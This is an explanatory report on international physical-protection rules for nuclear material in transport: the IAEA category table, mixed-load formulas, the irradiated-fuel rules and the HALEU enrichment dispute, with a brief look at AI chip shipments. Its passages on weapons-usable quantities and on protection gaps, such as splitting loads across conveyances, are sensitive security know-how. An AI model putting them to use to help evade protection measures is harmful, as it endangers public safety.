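# Physical protection standards for nuclear material in international transport, and whether AI chip shipments could use them

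## What is protected in transit, and by which rules

Physical protection means measures against the theft and sabotage of nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Such material often crosses borders on its way between fuel plants, reactors and research centres. States that ship it follow a treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, and recommendations from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Both sort the material into three categories and set rules for each on storage, escorts, communication and notice. Category I gets the strictest protection. The scheme might also serve as a model for shipments of advanced AI chips, whose movement across borders some governments now try to control.

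Material in transit is away from the fences and guards of a site, and thieves take advantage of this. States reported 4,626 incidents to the IAEA's trafficking database between 1993 and 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026), 55 percent of the thefts happened during authorized transport. The count includes all kinds of radioactive material, such as the sources that hospitals and construction firms use, so it does not measure how often plutonium is stolen.

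### Why a few kilograms matter

A nuclear weapon relies on a chain reaction in which a nucleus absorbs a neutron, splits, and releases more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Few materials can sustain this reaction fast enough for an explosion. One is uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium; nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly in gas centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. The range between 5 and 20 percent, known as HALEU, is the subject of a separate dispute. Plutonium, another such material, hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and uranium-233 forms from thorium in the same way.

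Making plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 takes an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a chemical separation plant. Almost no group other than a state could manage this, but a group that stole the material wouldn't need to. The IAEA warned in the 1989 version of its recommendations, *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, that a technically competent group could build a nuclear explosive device from any of the three. The top category starts at two kilograms of plutonium, which as solid metal would fit in a teacup. Weapons programmes and civilian holders have hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium in 22 countries, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

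Fuel that has been used in a reactor, called irradiated fuel, contains fission fragments that give off intense radiation. Anyone who handles it without heavy shielding risks a lethal dose, and its plutonium can't be used in a weapon until someone separates it chemically. The rules therefore allow a lower category for strongly irradiated fuel. It is unclear how much protection the radiation provides, since it may not deter a thief who is prepared to die. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), a plan for the next version of the recommendations, lists concerns about such "self-protection" among the reasons for the previous rewrite.

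### Safeguards and safety are something else

Physical protection is a state's own work to protect nuclear material against thieves, saboteurs and disloyal employees. It differs from safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks whether the state itself is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

The IAEA has inspectors for safeguards but not for physical protection. In 2025 its safeguards staff carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). On physical protection, the IAEA stated in 1989 that it had no responsibility for providing, supervising or implementing a state's system, and that it would assist only on request. States do invite its experts to review their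 arrangements, but *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, counts just "more than 100" such missions since 1996.

Safety covers accidents, including crashes, leaks, and radiation doses to drivers and bystanders. It has its own IAEA transport regulations, and security measures are added to them. The two occasionally conflict. A placard on a truck warns firefighters that the cargo is radioactive, but it also helps a thief identify the truck. The IAEA says a state may allow placards to be removed from high-risk shipments, but only if its transport safety authority approves and other measures make up for the missing warning.

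### The order of the documents

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is the main binding text. It originally focused on international transport, and it covers nuclear material for peaceful purposes, not material in weapons programmes. States that join must protect shipments at set levels, help one another recover stolen material, and make theft of the material a serious crime.

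Other international instruments, including a UN convention against nuclear terrorism and UN Security Council resolution 1540, also bind states. The detailed advice on how to protect a shipment, however, is not binding. The IAEA publishes it in the Nuclear Security Series (NSS), which has four tiers, from general aims to technical detail: Fundamentals, Recommendations, Implementing Guides and Technical Guidance. INFCIRC/225 (short for "information circular") is one of the Recommendations and is also numbered NSS 13. Its implementing guide for shipments is the IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Material in Transport* (2015), or NSS 26-G. The newest document is the IAEA's *Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material in Transport* (2024), or NSS 46-T.

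The lower tiers mostly explain how to do what the upper tiers call for. For example, the recommendations call for a transport security plan, which sets out a shipment's route, measures, responsibilities and contingencies. The 2015 guide has a model outline for the plan, and the 2024 guidance explains how a shipper prepares it and how the authorities approve and evaluate it. In the 2024 guidance, the IAEA also emphasizes that security has to stay at the required level while cargo moves from ship to train, waits in a depot or passes from one carrier to another. National rules should match because, where they conflict, a shipment may sit in storage while officials sort out the paperwork, which raises the risk of theft.

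The word "should" appears throughout this guidance. According to the IAEA's editorial note, it indicates good practice and an international consensus that states need to take the measure in question "or equivalent alternative measures". A state can therefore follow the guidance by reaching the same level of protection another way. Doing nothing disregards the consensus but does not by itself break a treaty.

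Many states give the recommendations in INFCIRC/225 legal force by writing them into their own laws. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, use them as the standard of protection that a buyer must meet for certain exports. According to Sarah Case Lackner, a nuclear security researcher in Vienna, supply agreements and numerous bilateral treaties also give the recommendations force. But Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, reports that many national regulators, especially in the more advanced nuclear states, say they follow the spirit of the document rather than its every word. Two countries that both claim to apply INFCIRC/225 can therefore guard the same cargo differently.

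### From 1972 to Revision 5

The recommendations are older than the treaty. A panel of experts wrote the first version for the IAEA in 1972, and the IAEA published a revised text as INFCIRC/225 in 1975. Each government was solely responsible for guarding material, and still is. But the IAEA argued that other states had reason to care how well a government did it, particularly when material crossed borders and the effectiveness of one country's precautions depended on the next country's.

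The convention opened for signature in 1980 and entered into force on 8 February 1987. INFCIRC/225 was revised in 1989, partly to bring it into line with the convention, and again in 1993 and at the end of that decade. In 2005 the parties agreed to extend the convention to nuclear facilities, to material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to sabotage. The amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016, once enough parties had ratified it.

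Revision 5 of INFCIRC/225, from 2011, is still current. The 2005 amendment and the terrorist threat after 2001 were the main reasons for the revision. Bunn, Holgate, Kovchegin and colleagues, in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, call it a significant improvement and note that it was the first version with advice on protecting digital systems against cyber-attack.

### Revision 6

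That advice now looks limited on cyber-attacks and insiders. By Lackner's reading, Revision 5 mentions cyber-attacks in only two paragraphs, both in the chapters on facilities and stored material rather than the chapter on transport. NTI finds that the text also has little guidance on how to deal with insiders, although nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known involved one.

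The IAEA is at work on a Revision 6. NTI lists five priority areas:

- insider threats
- emerging threats
- information and computer security
- new and emerging technologies
- the sustainability and resilience of security arrangements, for instance in a pandemic

The IAEA's plan includes a sixth item, the points where safety and security meet. It does not list the category table among the gaps to fill.

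The plan calls for a "limited revision", mostly of single sentences and paragraphs. NTI would go further, such as by having states set up formal programmes against insider threats. Lackner favours the limited revision, for what seems a good reason. Some agreements automatically follow each new revision while others name a particular one, so an ambitious rewrite could leave states working from different texts for years.

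The revision is scheduled to take ten years, from the first review meeting in 2019 to publication in the second quarter of 2029. The member states' guidance committee approved the plan at the end of 2024, and experts started drafting in early 2025. The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI, 2025) listed the revision as under way in September of that year. Drafting is due to continue until February 2027, and governments are to comment between July and October 2027.

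### Grading the protection

Under the graded approach, protection gets stricter as the consequences of losing the material get worse. A drum of natural uranium, for example, does not warrant an armed convoy. For theft, the severity of the consequences is judged by how useful the material would be in a nuclear explosive. Basic measures apply to every shipment, and progressively stricter ones are added for Categories III, II and I.

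For material below Category III, the IAEA asks only for "prudent management practices", which a competent freight company already follows. The company accepts responsibility for the goods, follows the dangerous-goods rules, and guards against loss in proportion to the cargo's market value. For material in Categories I to III, market value does not determine how much protection a shipment gets.

The measures serve five functions. Deterrence means discouraging an attack beforehand, with measures such as visible guards or a convoy. Detection starts with a search of the vehicle before loading and continues on the road through tracking devices and human observation. Assessment means finding out whether an alarm is real and needs a response. Delay comes from locks, barriers and the vehicle's construction. Response comes from guards travelling with the shipment, or from a response force of police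 or soldiers sent to help.

Detection, assessment, delay and response stand or fall together, because they form a race against the clock:

delay remaining after detection > time to assess + time to respond

If a control centre needs 5 minutes to confirm an alarm and the police need another 25 to arrive, the vehicle and its guards have to hold attackers off for more than 30 minutes after the alarm. A door that attackers cut through before anyone notices adds nothing to this time. The functions can also partly substitute for one another. Where the law limits the number of guards or their weapons, the IAEA advises relying more on a vehicle that resists attack until help comes.

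How long the barriers must last depends on who is attacking, and states can account for this in two ways. A state can prescribe the measures for each category of material. Compliance is then simple to inspect and the government doesn't have to share secrets, but the rules adapt poorly to unusual shipments. Alternatively, a state can define a design basis threat, meaning the attacker capabilities that the protection must defeat, and let the shipper work out how. This gives the shipper more freedom and can cost less, but it requires expertise from both the state and the shipper, and the state must share part of its threat assessment with a company. Some states use a design basis threat for the most dangerous material and fixed rules for the rest.

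### The question about chips

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. A well-known example is the H100 from the American company Nvidia. Analysts measure hardware in H100-equivalents, each being the amount with the processing speed of one H100, so 1,000 chips that are twice as fast count as 2,000 H100-equivalents. US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Chips typically work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length keeps the score about the same whichever speed the manufacturer advertises. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800.

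A table could easily categorize accelerators by speed and number, as nuclear material is categorized by type and weight, but it is much less clear that the table would be worth having. That depends on whether losing a truckload of accelerators would do the kind of harm that justifies more than prudent commercial care, and whether escorts, advance notice and assurances between governments would prevent such a loss at a price the chip trade could bear.

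## The category table and how a cargo is classified

A single table gives a cargo's category based on its element, isotope, mass, enrichment if it is uranium, and whether it has been in a reactor. The table has been part of the convention since 1980, next to an annex called *Levels of Physical Protection to Be Applied in International Transport* (1980), and INFCIRC/225 has the same masses. The version below follows *Appendix M to Part 110*, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) copied the IAEA's table into its export regulations.

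| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233, unirradiated | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, unirradiated | At least 5 kg | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 10 but less than 20 percent, unirradiated | – | At least 10 kg | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
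| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above the natural level but to less than 10 percent, unirradiated | – | – | At least 10 kg |
| Irradiated fuel | – | Fuel made from thorium or from natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium (under 10 percent fissile) | – |

The masses in the uranium-235 rows refer to that isotope alone, not the total uranium. Five kilograms of uranium-235 is the amount in about 5.6 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or in 25 kg enriched to 20 percent. Power reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent reaches Category III only at 200 kg of uranium.

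Plutonium and uranium-233 have the same thresholds. Their top threshold is 40 percent of the one for uranium-235 in HEU, because a weapon needs less of them. The mix of isotopes in plutonium doesn't affect its category, except that plutonium with more than 80 percent plutonium-238 is outside the table. That isotope gives off enough heat to power spacecraft and is a very poor weapon material.

The category for uranium-235 depends heavily on enrichment and changes in steps. Five kilograms of the isotope is Category I at 20 percent enrichment, Category III at 19.9 percent, and below Category III at 9.9 percent. No amount of uranium enriched to less than 20 percent reaches Category I, a rule some specialists dispute.

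Cargoes below the last column are protected only by prudent management practice. These are small quantities, such as 15 g of plutonium or less, and any amount of natural uranium, depleted uranium or thorium. (The convention's footnote mentions only natural uranium; INFCIRC/225 adds the other two.) The IAEA extends the same treatment to material that meets all three of these conditions: it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity, its form minimizes the potential for dispersal, and nobody could practicably recover it. Traces of plutonium locked into glass for disposal might qualify, but plutonium that is merely difficult to extract would not.

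### Irradiated fuel

In the table, material counts as irradiated only if its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre without shielding. Fuel that has been in a reactor but gives off less than this counts as unirradiated. A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation dose.

Spent fuel above the line that started as natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, or as thorium, is Category II whatever its mass. Most of it was in a lower category when fresh, and the change is probably because of what forms in the reactor. Spent fuel from a power reactor is roughly 1 percent plutonium, so 200 kg of it contains about 2 kg, which would be Category I if separated. A state may assign this fuel a different category after considering the circumstances.

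The other rule covers fuel that was in Category I or II before irradiation because of its original fissile content. A state may lower it by one category while its radiation stays above 1 gray per hour. Research reactor fuel with 6 kg of uranium-235 in HEU could therefore travel as Category II. Because radiation fades, the same fuel may fall below that level after some decades in storage and return to Category I.

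The reduction assumes that radiation would incapacitate thieves before they could finish. The IAEA now tells states to consider carefully whether to use it, because a thief with basic knowledge and resources could plausibly finish first. A dose of 4 to 5 grays kills about half of the people who receive it without treatment, usually after weeks. At the threshold of 1 gray per hour, someone standing a metre from the fuel would need roughly four hours or more to absorb that much. Handling the fuel directly would give a much higher dose, and recently discharged fuel emits far more than the threshold. But radiation at the threshold itself could eventually kill a thief without stopping the theft.

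### Adding up a mixed load

A truck can carry plutonium and enriched uranium together, each in an amount below a threshold. The IAEA advises categorizing the total on the conveyance, since a thief who takes the truck gets all of it. The total excludes material that meets the three conditions for being irrecoverable.

The 2015 transport guide has a set of formulas for this. Each mass is divided by the threshold for its material, and the fractions are added. Let

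- P be the grams of plutonium and uranium-233 together,
- H the grams of uranium-235 in HEU,
- M the grams of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 10 but less than 20 percent,
- L the grams of uranium-235 in uranium enriched above natural but to less than 10 percent.

The tests are then:

Category I: P/2,000 + H/5,000 ≥ 1

Category II: P/500 + H/1,000 + M/10,000 ≥ 1

Category III: P/15 + H/15 + M/1,000 + L/10,000 ≥ 1

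The shipper applies the tests from the top down, and the first one the load meets gives its category. A load that meets none is below Category III. The top line omits M and L because uranium enriched to less than 20 percent has no Category I threshold, so no amount of it can put a mixed load in Category I.

The formulas can disagree with the table at the exact thresholds. For example, 500 g of plutonium gives exactly 1 in the Category II test, which would put it in Category II, but the table puts that amount in Category III. The IAEA advises using the table in such cases.

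The guide works through two examples. The first load has 1 kg of plutonium and 4 kg of HEU. Its Category I sum is 1,000/2,000 + 4,000/5,000 = 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so it is Category I, although either part alone would be Category II. The second load has 500 g of plutonium and 2.5 kg of HEU. Its Category I sum is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which is below 1, but its Category II sum is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, so it is Category II.

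These examples mistakenly give the mass of "uranium enriched to greater than 20%", but the formula uses only the mass of uranium-235. The sums are right if the 4 kg is all uranium-235. If it is 4 kg of uranium at 20 percent, it contains 0.8 kg of uranium-235, the Category I sum falls to 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66, and the load is Category II. With 1 kg of plutonium on board, 4 kg of uranium would have to be enriched to at least 62.5 percent to make the load Category I. The second example is Category II on either reading. A shipper who copied the first example literally might overprotect the cargo, which is better than underprotecting it, but could also end up disagreeing with the regulator about what is in the truck.

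The guide offers another method, which calculates a threshold for the mixture as a whole:

1/S = f₁/S₁ + f₂/S₂ + …

Here f₁ is the first material's share of the total mass, S₁ is that material's threshold for a given category, and S is the mixture's threshold for the same category. The load in the first example is 80% HEU and 20% plutonium, so 1/S = 0.8/5 + 0.2/2 = 0.26 and S is 3.85 kg for Category I. The load weighs 5 kg, which is above that threshold, so it is Category I. In the second example, S is 4 kg for Category I and 0.86 kg for Category II, so the 3 kg load is Category II.

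The IAEA lets each state choose either method. Both give the same result because they are the same calculation. Multiplying both sides of the equation by the total mass turns each share into a mass, and the right-hand side becomes the sum of fractions from the first method. The load in the first example is 5/3.85 = 1.3 times its threshold, the same as under the first method.

This arithmetic is at least as old as the convention. The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and plants. In an order on protecting its material, DOE (1979) multiplied the plutonium and uranium-233 by 2.5, added the uranium-235 in HEU, and classed the material as Category I if the total was 5,000 g or more. The first example comes to 2,500 + 4,000 = 6,500 g, again 1.3 times the limit. The order also covered smaller lots in the same area or shipment if someone could pick out and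 combine enough of them to reach the Category I amount.

### Dividing a load

If the total on one conveyance decides the category, a shipper can lower the category by using more conveyances. For example, 1.5 kg of plutonium on one truck is Category II, but splitting it into three separate 500 g loads makes each load Category III, which has lighter requirements for guards and planning.

The IAEA doesn't forbid replacing one Category II shipment with a series of Category III shipments. It says that security should not suffer for operational convenience, and that the decision should take into account the prevailing threat, the resources for dealing with several incidents at once, and the amount of material in transit at any given time. Three trucks on the road on the same day could need three police responses. If the loads go one after another, only 500 g is in transit at a time, but thieves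 get three chances and can learn from the first trip.

A cargo's classification also depends on what counts as one conveyance. Under the IAEA's transport safety regulations, a conveyance is a vehicle on the road and an aircraft in the air, but at sea it can be a whole vessel or just a hold, a compartment or a marked area of deck. Read literally, this means two holds of the same ship could be two conveyances, even though hijackers who took the ship would have both. The IAEA's 2024 guidance notes that when material is spread over several conveyances in a convoy, the security level may have to reflect the combined amount. This would close the easiest loophole, which is dividing a load among trucks that travel together.

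### A second scale for radioactive harm

The table ranks material by how useful it would be in a nuclear explosive. Plutonium is also dangerous to inhale, and a thief could scatter it with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". An amount far too small for a nuclear weapon could do serious harm this way, so the IAEA has shippers check loads in Category III and below against another scale.

This scale uses A2 values, which come from the safety regulations. The A2 value of a radioactive isotope is the activity that a standard "Type A" package may contain, and it rests on estimates of the doses people nearby would receive if a severe accident damaged the package. The shipper divides the activity of each isotope on board by its A2 value and adds up the results:

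number of A2 values = A(1)/A2(1) + A(2)/A2(2) + …

where A(1) is the activity of the first isotope, in trillions of decays per second. A load of 3,000 or more gets the "enhanced" security level for radioactive material. A load below 3,000 gets the "basic" level or, if its radioactivity is low enough, prudent management practice.

The IAEA calculates that 499 g of plutonium, just within Category III, comes to about 15,000 A2 values, five times the threshold for the enhanced security level. It therefore needs measures that Category III does not require, such as a transport security plan. At the same rate, about 100 g would reach the enhanced level, and 15 g, which is below Category III, would come to 450 A2 values and need at least the basic level. Plutonium from power reactors contains more short-lived isotopes than weapons-grade plutonium, so it has several times as many A2 values per gram,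 although the category table sets the same thresholds for both.

In the 2024 guidance, the 3,000 threshold applies to isotopes that are not on a separate list of common radioactive sources. For isotopes on that list, the enhanced level starts at ten times the "D value", the activity above which a source counts as dangerous. The IAEA didn't consider it realistic to require enhanced security for every source above the D value.

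Loads in Category I and II skip this step, since their category already determines the measures against theft. For every load, the state also assesses whether sabotage in transit could cause unacceptable radiological consequences. This depends on the contents, the packaging, the kind of attack, and whether the route passes through a city. Each state decides what is unacceptable, so two states on the same route may disagree. If these steps lead to different measures, the stricter ones apply.

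### Significant quantities

The IAEA uses another set of masses for safeguards, and they are several times larger. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device "cannot be excluded".

| Material | Category I starts at | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg | 8 kg |
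| Uranium-233 | 2 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 5 kg | 25 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium below 20 percent | No threshold | 75 kg |

The top category thus begins at a quarter of a significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for HEU. The amounts differ because the category masses determine how heavily a state guards material against theft, while significant quantities help set the goals of safeguards inspections. Significant quantities allow for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

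A bomb could also be made with less than a significant quantity, though people often describe that quantity as the minimum. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that DOE uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The IAEA's figure reflects the cost of inspections as well as physics. If the agency adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore considers it chronically underfunded and says this makes any change to the values politically charged.

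For physical protection, it makes sense to set the Category I threshold below 8 kg of plutonium. With the threshold at 2 kg, thieves who avoided Category I shipments would need to steal about four loads of just under 2 kg to gather 8 kg, and about two to gather DOE's 4 kg. If Category I started at 8 kg, a single load of 7.9 kg, nearly twice DOE's figure, would get only Category II protection.

### Chemical form and dilution

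The category table has no column for physical and chemical form or for degree of dilution, although INFCIRC/225 lists both among the factors that affect how useful material is for a weapon. Two kilograms of plutonium is therefore Category I whether it travels as a small lump of metal or makes up 5 percent of the 40 kg of uranium and plutonium in a shipment of reactor fuel. A thief would have to haul the fuel away and process it chemically before the plutonium could be used in a weapon.

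The IAEA does distinguish by form in its safeguards work, where it estimates how long it would take to turn material into finished metal parts for a bomb:

- 7 to 10 days for plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 metal
- one to three weeks for oxides and other pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures of plutonium and uranium, and scrap
- one to three months for material in irradiated fuel
- three to twelve months for uranium below 20 percent

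On these numbers, metal and oxide differ by only about two weeks at most. But the IAEA assumes that the necessary plants already exist, the processes have been tested, and the other parts of the bomb are ready. A state with a secret weapons programme might meet those conditions, but a group of thieves probably would not, and the chemistry could be the hardest part for them.

DOE accounts for a material's form with "attractiveness levels", which rate how readily the material could be used in a weapon. It determines the category from the level and the mass. In the version DOE used through the 2010s, level A covered assembled weapons, B pure products such as metal, C high-grade material such as oxides, D low-grade material, and E everything else, including highly irradiated material. Plutonium entered Category I at 2 kg on level B but only at 6 kg on level C. DOE has also had a Category IV,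 and an older order made that category's requirements the minimum for nuclear materials, so even a small or unattractive lot had some controls.

The drawback of this system is that somebody has to judge the level. A scale can settle whether a package contains 2 kg of plutonium, but people can disagree about whether a residue is high-grade or low-grade. If they do, DOE's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023) gives the final decision to a designated federal security official. Besides the category, DOE bases physical protection partly on a "roll-up" analysis, which checks whether smaller lots could add up to a higher category.

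The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear companies, has considered a simpler version. Borchardt (2009), in *Material Categorization and Future Fuel Cycle Facility Security-Related Rulemaking*, asked the commissioners for early direction on an approach that would include attractiveness. Rivers and Bukharin (2013), in *Material Attractiveness and Categorization Activities at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reported that analysis by Los Alamos National Laboratory and NRC staff had narrowed the question to one main attribute, the amount of dilution, which is easier to measure than attractiveness in general. Slides from NRC's *Enhanced Security for Special Nuclear Material* therefore add two classes, "moderately dilute" and "highly dilute". The staff expected most of the options for new rules to change security at existing facilities little or not at all, which suggests that the practical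 gain would be modest, at least until new kinds of plants open.

The credit given for diluting nuclear material should depend on what it is diluted with. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium because they are different elements, but separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 takes an enrichment plant. The table gives credit for this second, much stronger kind of dilution only for uranium-235, and has no enrichment bands for uranium-233. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) argues that uranium-233 mixed with enough uranium-238 can't be used to build a weapon either, and that technical experts widely recognize this. It also notes that the lighter requirements for low-enriched uranium greatly affect the cost of processing it. Owners of uranium-233 get no such saving for diluting it, which seems a clearer fault in the table than the equal treatment of metal and oxide.

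States have some freedom to correct these faults. The IAEA says they may adjust or subdivide the categories, or assign particular materials to them. For material that stays in the country, a state could use this freedom to relax protection as well as to tighten it. But for international shipments, the convention's annex binds its parties, and only its footnote on irradiated fuel lets a state choose another category. A state can add guards to an international shipment of plutonium metal, but it can't classify a shipment containing 2 kg of heavily diluted plutonium below Category I.

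## The dispute over uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent

A shipment of uranium enriched to at least 10 but less than 20 percent is in Category II if it contains at least 10 kg of uranium-235, and no larger quantity moves it into Category I. At 19.75 percent, the enrichment most designers of new reactors favour, about 51 kg of uranium reaches the Category II threshold. A tonne is still Category II, although it contains 197.5 kg of uranium-235, nearly 40 times the amount that puts highly enriched uranium in Category I. The category matters in transit because *Levels of Physical Protection to Be Applied in International Transport* calls for escorts and close contact with response forces only for Category I.

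The 20 percent threshold dates from a time when few people needed this material by the tonne. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) trace its US history in *Science*. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission was deciding what fuel it could export for research reactors. Drawing on studies from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, it concluded that uranium enriched below 10 percent could not be used in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium between 10 and 20 percent had "weapon significance" if there was enough of it. The commission therefore allowed exports up to 20 percent and limited the quantity.

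After another study in the 1960s, the commission dropped the limit on quantity and exempted all uranium enriched below 20 percent from its domestic security rules. In 1979 the NRC adopted 20 percent as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium. The reasons are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that officials saw little danger because a single research reactor held too little uranium for a weapon and simultaneous thefts from several seemed implausible. The commission's industry advisers also expected future reactors to run on plutonium, a much better bomb material.

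### Why the quantities are rising

Many of the reactors that companies now want to build can't run on fuel enriched to the usual 3 to 5 percent. A very small core loses many of its neutrons to the surrounding shielding, and richer fuel makes up for the loss. Fast reactors, which use neutrons without slowing them down, need a higher concentration of fissile material to sustain a chain reaction. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) estimates that such projects need from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of HALEU.

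In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's lobbying group, asked the government to make more than a hundred tons of HALEU available each year by the late 2020s. Supply is far smaller. Centrus Energy, an American enrichment company, had delivered 900 kg to the Department of Energy by June 2025, according to POWER Magazine's *Centrus Completes 900-kg HALEU Delivery to DOE*. A year later the department and Centrus finalized a $900 million order. According to *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract* (Patel, 2026), the order clears the way for the country's only HALEU plant to operate commercially.

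Meanwhile, the US government is allocating the HALEU it has. The third round includes fuel for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars and a small reactor for the US Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026). The fuel has to travel from enrichment plant to fuel factory to reactor, and the Department of Energy has awarded companies $11 million to design, modify and license transport packages for it.

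### The case for a higher category

Kemp and colleagues estimate that several hundred kilograms to about 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent could produce an explosion at least as large as the one at Hiroshima. They put the lower limit for a practical weapon at about 12 percent. They based these estimates on a simple published formula and open data. They also cite J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10 percent. If they are right, one power reactor could hold enough for a bomb, contrary to the old assurance that thieves would have to rob several sites.

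They would prefer to restrict power reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent enrichment. If reactors keep using richer fuel, they want "security-relevant quantities" moved from Category II, where they say protection aims to detect a theft early, to Category I, where it aims to prevent one. They also ask Congress to have the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, commission a new study from weapons laboratory experts. An independent body would review the study because the department funds HALEU projects and so has a conflict of interest.

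The article gives no mass threshold for Category I. Lyman, who co-wrote it and is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has since proposed about 20 kg of uranium-235. That is roughly 100 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent, or 200 kg at 10 percent. The proposed threshold is four times the one for HEU, which allows for the material being harder to use. It is still well below the several hundred kilograms in the *Science* estimate, and the thresholds for plutonium and HEU leave a similar margin.

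### The replies

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, answered in an open letter that it was "unconvinced". It said research reactors worldwide had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion or misuse. It argued that making a weapon from HALEU would be highly complex, and impossible with some types of fuel. It objected most to the United States changing the definition of weapons-usable uranium on its own, because the existing definition came out of decades of work with other countries through the IAEA.

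The 60-year record offers limited reassurance because it comes mostly from reactors with the small quantities that made HALEU seem harmless. The society also relies heavily on IAEA safeguards. These are a good answer to one claim in the *Science* article, that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb", because that claim is about governments misusing their own fuel. But safeguards do little to settle how well a truck carrying HALEU should be guarded, which is a matter of physical protection.

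Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, doubt that the formula works at such low enrichment. They also accuse Kemp and colleagues of quoting Mark selectively. In the same testimony, Mark said such a weapon was "possible on paper to imagine" and that the penalties in its design were "quite tremendous". Publicly available reports from US national laboratories take a similar position, which Lyman summarizes as the view that such a weapon is impractical but not impossible.

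Cosgrove and Read also object that the article hardly considers how a limit of 10 or 12 percent would affect reactor designs. Larger reactors that use TRISO fuel, tiny uranium particles in protective coatings, could probably run on uranium enriched to less than 10 percent, but smaller ones would become unviable. Fast reactors would have to be abandoned or fuelled with plutonium, which might well be worse for nonproliferation. They note that the article bases its claim of "modest" economic consequences on the proceedings of one workshop about microreactors, and that the finding doesn't apply to other designs.

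This is a strong argument against banning the fuel, but a weaker one against guarding it better. The sentence about "modest" consequences refers to a 10 to 12 percent threshold for Category I protection. Companies could still use fuel above that threshold if they paid for the security. Neither side estimates how much that would cost. The cost of armed escorts for every fuel delivery could determine whether a company can profitably sell small reactors to remote towns.

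Cosgrove and Read think that without classified information it is nearly impossible to judge how hard it would be to build a HALEU weapon. They support a new study, provided its authors have not settled on a lower limit beforehand. The US government seemed to agree that a study was needed. Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, replied in *Science* in January 2025 that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission one from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. According to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), Hruby named reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors in the risk. Of these, the category table uses only enrichment and quantity.

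### What US regulators have changed

The NRC has so far kept the category boundaries and worked on the requirements for Category II. Its rules for sites with Category II material date from 1979. After the attacks of September 2001, it ordered extra security at fuel plants with Category I and Category III material. It wrote no equivalent measures for Category II because no fuel plant held a Category II quantity at the time. When companies began to plan for HALEU, NRC staff evaluated their plans case by case and used licence conditions to add measures for particular sites.

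The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a rule proposed in June 2026, would replace this improvisation with a general standard. At present, a site has to provide "early" detection of theft. Under the proposal, it would have to detect intruders and the removal of material "promptly", and delay a bulk theft long enough for response forces to impede the thieves and help recover the material. The site would also need background checks for staff with unescorted access and, where practicable, agreements with the police that include estimated response times. The emphasis on bulk theft suits HALEU because stealing several hundred kilograms would require a vehicle.

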